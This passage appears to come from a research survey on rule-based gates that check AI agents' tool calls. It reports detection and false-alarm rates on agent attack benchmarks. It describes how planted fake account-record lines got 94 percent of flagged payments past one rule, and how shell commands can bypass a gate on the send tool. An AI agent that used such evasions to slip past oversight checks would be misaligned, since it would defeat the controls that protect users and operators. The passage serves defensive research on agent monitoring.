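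The rules flagged 71.8 percent of the 483 attacks in STAC and 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, or 29.3 percent. In banking tasks, where legitimate requests often involve a payment, they flagged 79.2 percent of harmless runs.

A gate with these rates would be unworkable. If one run in 1,000 contained a successful attack, 10,000 runs would produce about 7 correct alarms and more than 2,900 false ones. Even a false-alarm rate of 2.3 percent would produce about 230 false alarms in those 10,000 runs, which would contain only 10 attacks.

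Most of the false alarms come from gaps in the recordings. Each AgentDojo run has only one message from the user, sent before the agent starts, so no run can contain a later approval. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore flags every payment, and a list of risky tool names would give the same results. In STAC, the user gives permission before the harmful step in only 0.6 percent of the runs. The user gives such permission before a change to the data in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations in which the agent must ask for confirmation.

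The recordings also lack times, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues propose that test collections record twelve fields for each event, including the time, the recipient, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after. For an email agent with several drafts, a log would need to record at least which draft each approval belongs to.

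More specific rules can reduce false alarms. One rule flagged only payments to accounts that had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier data. In banking, it flagged 24 percent of harmless runs, compared with 44 percent for the generic payment rule, but detection fell from 79 to 70 percent. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 25 harmless banking runs.

An attacker can defeat this rule by planting a line that looks like an entry in the account records. Such lines made 94 percent of the flagged payments pass. The researchers then changed the rule to trust an account only if it appeared in the answer to a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the planted lines from working without changing detection or false alarms. The two versions gave identical results on recordings without this attack, so ordinary test data would not have revealed the weakness.

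All these results come from replaying recordings, so they show which calls a gate would have stopped but not what the agent would have done next.

### What a gate adds and what it misses

A gate checks every call in every real run, including those on paths that testing before deployment didn't reach. It can block a twelve-call violation at the last call as easily as a four-call one. It can also catch violations that the model doesn't cover, such as one caused by a tool missing from the model, as long as it can observe what that tool does. It can't correct a badly worded rule, such as one that only requires approval at some earlier time.

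A gate also can't check meaning that its rule doesn't encode. If a person approves an email with the wrong price, the email rule lets it through. The five generic rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6 percent of the unsafe records in R-Judge, a collection of labelled agent records in which much of the harm lies in what the text says.

A gate also can't block effects that bypass it. For example, a gate on the send tool doesn't stop a shell command that sends an email directly. The containment proof described earlier has the same limit. Tether observes more of what a command does, but it can't trace what a remote database does with a request. A gate at the right interface still needs the right conditions. In the database experiments by Zheng, Long and colleagues, all five extra hazards that the declared conditions did not cover got past the check.

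Refusing a call can itself cause harm, as Elkoussy and Perez warn. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and the gate then refuses the new booking, the customer has no flight. The engineer can find such cases by adding the gate to the model and checking that, from every state in which the gate refuses a call, the agent can still finish safely or undo its work. The email agent passes this check because it can ask for a new approval after a refused send.
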